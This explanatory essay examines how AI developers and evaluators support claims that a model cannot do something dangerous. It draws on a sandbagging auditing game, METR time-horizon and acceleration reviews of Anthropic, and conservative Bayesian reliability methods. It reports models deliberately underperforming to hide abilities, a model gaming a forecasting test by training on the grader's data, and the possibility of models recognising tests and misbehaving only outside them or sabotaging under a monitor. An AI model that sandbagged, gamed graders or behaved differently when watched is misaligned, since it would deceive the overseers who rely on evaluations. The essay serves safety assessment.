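*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners. A model is *sandbagging* when it conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two of them scored at least ten percentage points below their true ability on some test, and the other three were harmless decoys. A second team of three or four people, who did not know how the models had been trained, had to identify the sandbagging models and state their confidence. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident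 that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each decoy was, with evidence that a referee could follow.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two models with a hidden ability and wrongly flagged all three decoys, which had suspicious-looking but harmless habits. Tools that read the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models but also gave false alarms, and the testers didn't know how far to trust them. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the testers were allowed to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

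In an easier practice round, the testers had also missed one of two. That makes two misses in four cases before they could use training, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate. But these testers were specialists with good tools and several weeks of working time, so the result is a reason not to assume that a typical assessor would notice.

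Drawing out the models' hidden ability went better. When the researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every one showed its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, which made it hard to tell which models had been underperforming on purpose. That hardly matters for a claim that a model can't do something, because a company checking for a dangerous ability needs to see the model's best performance and doesn't need to know whether its earlier failures were deliberate.

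The training worked only with examples from the test in question. So someone must have a correct answer to show the model, which may be impossible for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out. Both models with hidden abilities in the main game also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to bring out in models built for an experiment than in a model that conceals them for reasons of its own.

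### When the claim keeps its weight

An inability claim is most convincing when the model can't do a step that the harm requires. An assessor who can name that step and explain why there is no way around it has some mechanistic understanding, and the model's skill at the other steps then doesn't matter. The argument fails if a user, another program or a second AI model can supply the missing step, so the assessor has to test the model with the people, programs and other models it is likely to be used with.

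The model should also be far below the level at which it becomes dangerous, and someone should have measured the distance. On most tests this is hard to express, because, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, there is no obvious way to compare scores on different benchmarks. METR's time horizons put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. Suppose that a harmful project would take a human expert 400 hours, and that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reports for recent models. The time until the horizon reaches 400 hours is then:

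months left = 3.6 × log₂(400 / time horizon in hours)

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The last column of the table allows for this. The three horizons are roughly those of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Time horizon | Margin | Months left | Months left if the true horizon is 2.3 times as long |
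|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 80 times | 23 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 33 times | 18 | 14 |
| 40 hours | 10 times | 12 | 8 |

The error always takes about four months off the time available, which is tolerable when the margin is large but amounts to a third of the time when it is small. The table also overstates the time available if an attacker can try many times, because a time horizon marks the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model could manage the 400-hour project once in 100 attempts well before its horizon reaches 400 hours. The doubling rate also only describes past results, and one model may jump ahead of the trend.

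Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold margin in the easy range would have given an assessor much less protection than it seemed to.

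#### Margins that nobody can measure

As models improve, tests have fewer tasks left that the models fail. Cotra reports that METR's test was nearly saturated by March 2026, and that the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 66 hours, the 18 months in the table would shrink to nine.

METR responded by adding longer tasks, and published the results in November. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Cotra had already mentioned that METR had to guess the human time more often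 for long tasks than for shorter ones. The scale therefore becomes less certain in the range where the margin is small.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, and the models still fell short on these. The models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may therefore lack something an AI needs to do research by itself. But no program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so METR had to ask its employees. Evaluators need experts' judgments to show that a model lacks judgment, so the conclusion depends on how reliable those experts are.

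#### Effort and expiry dates

A failed test means little unless the testers tried hard to get a success. Clymer and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples of the task, as the best method available in 2024 for getting one. Failure after this training is strong evidence that the model can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. They consider failure after trial-and-error training weaker evidence. Testers can also give the model more time, more attempts and better tools than a likely attacker would have, and report how much each addition raised the score. If the last few additions made no difference, there is some reason to think the next one won't either.

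Even a well-supported claim should have an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a *deployment window* and require a new assessment to extend it, much as other industries renew certificates. Feakins and colleagues point out that in established safety engineering, a safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired. The British nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, and a reactor changes much more slowly than the software around an AI model.

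An expiry date is useful only if the developer can act when it arrives. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back, as Goemans and colleagues note. The judgment "it cannot do this" then has to stay true with every tool anyone later builds for the model.

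## What happened when staff judgment was used to rule out automated AI research?

Anthropic has to judge whether each new model could do the work of the company's own researchers. It worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, leading to better AI that speeds up the research further. A model that can't do research can't start such a loop, so for a while the company could rely on an inability claim. Outsiders can follow what happened to that claim in unusual detail because Anthropic published much of its reasoning and let METR examine some of the evidence.

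### The tests stop working

Anthropic began with rule-out evaluations. It gave each model research tasks and estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. In one task, the model had to make a program for AI chips run faster. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. As long as models scored below such thresholds, Anthropic could argue that they lacked abilities serious research requires.

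The table gives results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mark, with equivalent expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up chip code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
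| Speeding up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview passed every mark in the table except the one for the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided evidence that a model was below the dangerous level, and did not use them to reach its verdict.

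The first row also shows that a model's failure to reach a threshold can be misleading, because the result depends on the scaffolding. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, just below the eight-hour mark, but a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version, well past the 40-hour mark. High scores needed checking too, because Mythos Preview cheated in ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the forecasting task, for example, it found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the best scores.

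### Asking the people who do the job

Anthropic's researchers know what their job involves, and many try every day to get a model to do parts of it. If tests can't show whether a model could replace them, it seems reasonable to ask them.

When Anthropic asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, none of them thought it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members about Claude Opus 4.6. The main question was whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted these five again, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become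 more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. These were probably five different people, though Anthropic doesn't say, because someone who thinks a model already qualifies is unlikely to put its chance of qualifying later at 50%. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6.

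Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave a higher-risk answer about Opus 4.6, and probably five of 18 did about Mythos Preview. These shares are almost the same, although Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted. Both models may have been about equally far from replacing a researcher, but there is no evidence that the surveys could have detected a model that was getting close.

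### A judgment whose basis nobody could show

Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview mainly on the basis of its extensive daily use of the model, rather than the survey. The model did not seem close to being able to replace researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies its safety policy. The officer had talked to employees and observed how research was going. Anthropic considered the judgment informed but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on every task that was clear enough to use as a formal test.

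There is a good argument for relying on staff judgment. If a model can do everything that a program can grade, its remaining weaknesses must be in work that no program can grade, and only people who know that work will notice them. Surveyed staff named several such weaknesses, including poor judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing and difficulty managing a vague task for a week. But an officer who was wrong could give the same explanation, so it doesn't help a reader judge how reliable the officer is.

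Anthropic tried to convey the officer's impression by describing some of the model's failures. An employee asked Mythos Preview whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory answers and tested which was right only when the employee told it to. In another case, after it had finished speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

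Anthropic had Claude search internal complaints for cases that were representative and easy to share, and people then checked what it found. The cases show that the model had faults a good researcher wouldn't have, but a list of failures can't show how often the model succeeded or how useful it was despite its faults. Several full-time employees had been working on such faults for months without removing them, which is better evidence. It makes it less likely that three more months of better scaffolding would have been enough.

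### METR's objections to the survey

METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026 and published the results in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats the survey of 16 people as the main evidence for the claim that the model lacked dangerous research ability. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but did neither.

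The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at one in a thousand would both have chosen it. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic would have received the same reassuring result, so the result is of little use for showing that the risk is very low. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

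The survey's wording also suggested which answer was expected. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a stricter safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, but it could easily have influenced someone undecided between two answers.

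A subtler problem was that Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. This corrects mistakes in one direction only, even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 thought the model qualified, but one of them misread the question and chose the lowest answer. Two people who didn't think it qualified chose a higher answer by mistake, so the first count would be five. Talking to those five would correct two mistakes and reduce the count to three, while talking to all 16 would give the correct count of four.

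Employees may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to tick a box. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think there had been strong pressure. But it found that one of the five never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, on the grounds that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

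METR also thought 16 answers was a small number. If the fifteen who answered were a random sample of the research staff, up to 18% of all researchers could still have thought the model qualified, using the same 95% limit that applies to a clean track record. For the seven people asked about Sonnet 4.5, the limit is 35%. A larger survey would give a better estimate of what the staff believed, but METR had a more basic doubt about whether those beliefs were accurate.

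### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR had a particular reason for that doubt. In early 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random for each one whether they could use AI tools. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. After the trial, they still thought AI had reduced their time by 20%.

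So for a task that would take ten hours without AI, they expected to need 7.6 hours with it. They actually needed 11.9, but afterwards believed they had needed about eight. Although they had just done the work themselves many times, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, but in February 2026 it reported that it no longer trusted the design. Returning programmers seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no effect. Many participants left out tasks they refused to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speedup was likely larger than the measured one.

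If Anthropic's staff had overestimated their models, as the programmers did in 2025, the survey would have erred on the side of caution. That is a fair reply to METR, but it assumes that people always err in the same direction. Staff also had the harder task of predicting what a model could do after other people had spent three months improving its tools, and METR was especially skeptical that they could do this for a model they had hardly used.

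Later estimates of productivity at Anthropic differed widely. Kwa (2026) of METR started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

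### Why METR accepted the conclusion

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR also had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared details of how its staff used the model, the model's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this private information meaningful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

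The claim about Opus 4.6 was therefore probably true, but the survey was not a good reason to believe it. When an inability claim is already likely, staff can be right about it without adding much evidence. METR's agreement came too late to help with the original decision, because Anthropic had to judge Opus 4.6 when it released the model in February, before anyone outside the company had months of experience with it.

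According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview was the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours, the range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. If Anthropic's survey was weak evidence for the next model too, METR's own tests were now less able to make up for it.

#### The step that the survey left out

METR also objected to the argument that connected the survey to the risk. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every dangerous field because it assumed models would master AI research first. METR thought this assumption was likely true but wanted an explicit argument for it, with evidence from fields such as biology.

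A bigger problem was that AI can greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. Suppose models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only decided what to study. Every survey participant could truthfully say that no model was a drop-in replacement for a researcher, even though progress might be several times faster. METR rated this a significant issue, and within six months it turned out to be the most important one.

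### Faster research without replacing researchers

By April, Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold that a model would cross if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The questions in the staff survey were still mainly about replacement.

Anthropic used a different test to rule out acceleration. It combined many benchmark results into a single index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, and checked whether its models were improving faster than before. If they were not, AI could not be accelerating progress. Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend, so the test could not rule out acceleration. There were also few benchmarks hard enough to place the model precisely on the index. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than help from AI, so its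 verdict again depended on judgment, and it said it was moderately less confident than before.

Anthropic did consider the possibility METR had raised. It thought a model was unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically unless it could replace many senior researchers, or had extreme abilities in a few important areas that its staff would readily notice. In July, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5, which it said was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the threshold.

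In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company expressed less certainty in a longer private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

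METR, which had access to the private version, used its figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both are accurate, but people who hear that a company has not reached a threshold will probably assume that there is some distance left. Here the estimate was 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

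METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic wanted the threshold to trigger at the start of a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast.

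### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

On the same day, METR published a second document, which assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

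Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. According to Brinsa, the main analysis, which used Anthropic's index, gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about benchmark difficulty, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

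A slow period before October 2025 could also have made the later progress look faster than it was. But the newest internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and outsiders who saw only the released models would have missed this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent system cards.

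METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI's help was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the speedup came from AI.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Cotra, who writes in a personal capacity and did not see the redacted evidence, shows that both numbers could be right, so the gap between them is not enough reason to dismiss the staff's estimate, even after the 2025 trial.

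Better models come from more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

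Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which both matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, researchers must get four times as much done to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate of the speedup Anthropic now needs is about ten times, close to the 12 staff reported. The calculation is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But it shows that a statement about personal productivity is weak evidence about the pace of research until someone has worked out how the two are connected.

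### What the staff's judgment was worth

If METR's estimate is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress while it was still mainly helping people do research. In April, Anthropic had thought such a speedup unlikely unless AI could replace many senior researchers or had some extreme ability that people would readily notice. The staff who said that no model could replace an entry-level researcher may have been right every time, but their answers were poor evidence about acceleration, which they had mostly not been asked to judge.

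No one has measured how often the survey or the officer's judgment gives false assurance. To do that, Anthropic would have to ask staff about several models that had clearly crossed the threshold, and no model has indisputably crossed it. Surveys of 7, 16 and 18 people at a single company also can't show how often staff elsewhere would be wrong, or whether a well-designed survey would have done better. They don't show that Anthropic's employees were biased, either. METR found specific faults in how the company collected and summarized their answers, most of which would be easy to fix.

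People outside the company did no better. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These forecasters underestimated how much AI would help Anthropic, whereas the programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much it helped them, so a listener can't correct such judgments by always adjusting them in the same direction.

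Most readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust too, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR told them that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer at the time, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

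## Do conservative bounds keep their weight when point estimates do not?

METR's figures for the speedup at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so any single figure was open to doubt. But someone could have claimed "at most three times as fast" without choosing between them.

A conservative bound can be correct even when experts know too little to give an accurate point estimate, because it only has to be on the safe side of the truth. Suppose one engineer thinks that a reactor's shutdown system fails once in 5,000 emergencies, and another thinks it fails once in 500,000. They disagree by a factor of 100, but both can accept a bound of at most one failure in 1,000.

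Experts sometimes estimate an upper limit more accurately than a median. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, mention a study in which industrial hygienists estimated chemical workers' exposure. The hygienists substantially overestimated the median exposure but were reasonably accurate about the level that only one measurement in ten would exceed.

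A looser bound also helped British regulators license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the dispute over the software that had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The software was originally required to have a failure probability of at most one in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system without software. The regulators accepted this figure, and extensive tests later supported it with high confidence.

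At one stage, some of the reasoning about Sizewell B seems to have treated one in 1,000 as a fact. People thought this figure was cautious enough because they were reasonably confident that the software met the original target. Whether that reasoning is justified depends on how often experts' cautious limits are wrong.

### How often the truth falls outside experts' ranges

A 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that 20% to 45% of true values typically fall outside such ranges, citing Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* and other studies. In the 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa studied how well untrained people could give ranges for quantities they didn't know. Half of the true values should have fallen inside people's 50% ranges, but twice as many fell outside as inside, according to a passage quoted in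 *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

A safety bound is like the upper end of such a range, so it should fail only 1% of the time. If half of the misses are true values above the range, the bound fails 10% to 22% of the time.

Physicists estimate their uncertainty more carefully than most people and still underestimate it. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) examined old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. Physicists report each measurement with a standard deviation, which indicates the typical size of its error. If these figures were right and errors followed a bell curve, about 2% of newer results would be more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. The actual share was between about 10% and 40%.

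One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Another is a quantity related to the difference between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. If the errors followed a bell curve, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 billion times. The early experiments probably shared an error, and their agreement made the wrong answer look more secure.

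Knowing a subject doesn't seem to make people's ranges more reliable. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students about the technology industry and about the students' university. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices missed about equally often. Both groups had expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

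Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling experts to widen their ranges was not good enough, because the error varied so much between people and between questions. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, found similar variation among professionals. They analyzed about 5,000 ranges from expert studies that Cooke and others had collected. The experts had stated 90% confidence in each range, and the true values later became known. Overconfidence differed between questions, though much of that may have been chance. It also differed significantly between studies and between experts in the same study, so a correction that is right for one expert will be too small for another.

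*Not Normal* (2016) also reports that mistakes and unknown problems in scientific measurements appear to produce far more extreme errors than a bell curve would predict. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model in which experts underestimate their own standard deviation by a factor that varies from case to case. With a bell curve, 5% of errors are larger than two stated standard deviations. In their model, the share is about 25% when fitted to physical and environmental measurements, and almost half when fitted to forecasts of population and energy use. By this model, a physicist would have to make a 95% range about twice as wide for it to contain the true value 95% of the time, and an energy forecaster about four times as wide.

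Even when forecasters learn more, their ranges may not become more reliable. The energy data include nearly 400 projections of 1990 US demand that the government published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were as large relative to the ranges as before.

### How doubt limits what a bound can prove

Bishop and colleagues calculated how much a small doubt about a bound matters. Suppose an expert says that a system's failure probability is at most y, is confident of this to degree 1 − x, and will say nothing more. If the bound holds, the failure probability is at worst y. If it doesn't, the system may fail every time, as in the worst case for a replaced system. Averaging the two cases gives:

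(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident in "at most one in a thousand", the worst case is about 1.1%, the same as for the replaced system. The table shows the worst case at higher and lower confidence and with a much stricter bound.

| Confidence in the bound | Worst case if the bound is 1 in 1,000 | Worst case if the bound is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
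| 95% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

At 99% confidence, making the bound a thousand times stricter barely changes the worst case. The formula treats the expert's doubt and the claimed bound alike, so an expert who is 99.9% confident in "at most 1%" provides the same assurance as one who is 99% confident in "at most 0.1%".

The people at Sizewell B would have needed 99.91% confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as certain, and "reasonably confident" is far short of that. Evidence on ranges shows that experts' stated confidence is usually too high, which makes the problem worse. If bounds that an expert gives with 99% confidence fail 10% of the time, the worst case is just over 10%, however strict the bounds are.

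It helps if the expert can also say how bad the system could be if the bound is wrong. Suppose the failure probability would certainly be at most 10% in that case. The worst case becomes 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.2% instead of 1.1%. A backup system or restrictions on what the software controls might support the 10% limit. But that limit needs its own evidence, because any doubt about it also applies to the 0.2% result.

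### Starting from what one can justify

Bishop and colleagues considered the worst-case formula too conservative to be useful by itself, but found that tests quickly improve the result. Their method is now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have evidence for so many judgments, so they often choose a convenient curve, whose shape can affect the answer.

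In the conservative version, the engineers first state only what they can justify. For example, they might be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 2,000, or 0.05%, and have no further opinion. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The engineers find the one that gives the worst answer after they update on the test results with Bayes' rule, and use that answer.

Before any tests, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. But such a system could not pass even one test. After a pass, the worst possibility is a system bad enough to be dangerous but good enough to have passed. If its failure probability is z, the risk after n passes is:

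[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ y + x(1 − z)ⁿ z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

The engineers choose the z that makes this as large as possible. After one pass, the worst z is about one half. After 50 passes, it is about one in 50, because a much worse system would probably have failed a test and a much better one would add little risk. The table gives some of the results Bishop and colleagues calculated.

| Tests passed without failure | Worst case, starting from 90% confidence | Worst case, starting from 99% confidence |
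|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

Passing fifty tests helps the less confident engineers more than starting out 99% confident would have. But the worst case can never fall below 0.05%, however many tests the system passes, because the engineers never said the system might be better than that.

They can get a lower worst case if they believe the system may have no faults at all. If they are 99% confident in the bound, as before, and 90% confident that the system is perfect, the worst case after 50 passes is about 0.012%. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with this kind of belief than with claiming that a faulty system fails extremely rarely. A formal proof of correctness may justify believing that a very simple program is perfect, but the belief isn't justified for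 a language model with known faults.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) generalize the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor can divide the possible failure rates into several ranges and state a probability for each. With more and narrower ranges, the result gets closer to that of ordinary Bayesian inference. The general version also covers systems that have failed some of their tests.

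They compare the two methods for software that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 emergencies correctly. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the software must pass 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor states the same beliefs for only three ranges of failure rate and assumes the worst case within them, it must pass between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' boundaries. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first method and between 52,000 and 63,000 for the second. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 tests therefore came from the assumption about how probability was spread within each range.

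### When passing tests lowers confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but failures often come in clusters, for example when an aircraft flies into turbulence or one error corrupts a program's memory and causes more. Salako and Zhao found that ignoring this possibility can make claims about reliability "extremely optimistic". Another of their papers, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that the possibility of clustering can even make a perfect test record count against a system.

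Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is good and sees a 10% chance that it is bad. A good system fails at random, once in 1,000 uses on average, so it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. A bad system's failures all cluster together, so it has a 10% chance of failing every test in a series and a 90% chance of passing every test, whether the series has one test or a million.

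After 1,000 passes, the assessor's confidence that the system is good falls from 90% to 79%, and after 3,000 it is 33%. A good system would probably have failed at least once by then. A single failure in the middle of 1,000 tests would have been more reassuring, because it would have ruled out the bad system in this example.

The effect depends on what assessors believe about good systems. If they think a good system might never fail, a clean record doesn't count against it. The result is also the least confidence the evidence allows, not the most reasonable estimate. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to work out, before testing, how confident they need to be, because below a certain level even favorable results will eventually reduce their conservative confidence.

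If an AI model recognizes tests and misbehaves only outside them, its failures are clustered in this way. A model with ordinary faults makes occasional mistakes in tests too. If a company's models have always made some mistakes in tests and the newest one makes none in 3,000, the company should check whether the model has improved or has learned to recognize the tests.

### Which way is cautious?

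To choose a conservative estimate, an assessor has to know which direction of error is safer. This is easy to tell for the failure rate of a shutdown system, but in other cases an estimate that looks cautious may not be cautious.

Suppose software fails during its 4,602 tests, and the engineers fix the fault and start again from zero. This ignores the failure, although it looks strict because it also discards the tests the software passed. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the repair made no difference. With the uniform prior from the earlier example, this approach requires 9,229 tests in total after one failure. Starting again requires at most 9,204, and only 4,702 if the failure came in the hundredth test.

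In AI safety, an assumption can be cautious in one part of an argument and reckless in another. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another for sabotage. Assuming the model is more capable than tests suggest is cautious for the copy that might commit sabotage but optimistic for the copy that has to detect it. No single estimate of the model's ability is conservative for the whole arrangement, so the company would need a high estimate of the monitored copy's skill at hiding sabotage and a low estimate of the monitor's skill at detecting it.

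Salako and Muhammad likewise write that conservatism in priors is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model, so engineers can't find it once and reuse it for every question.

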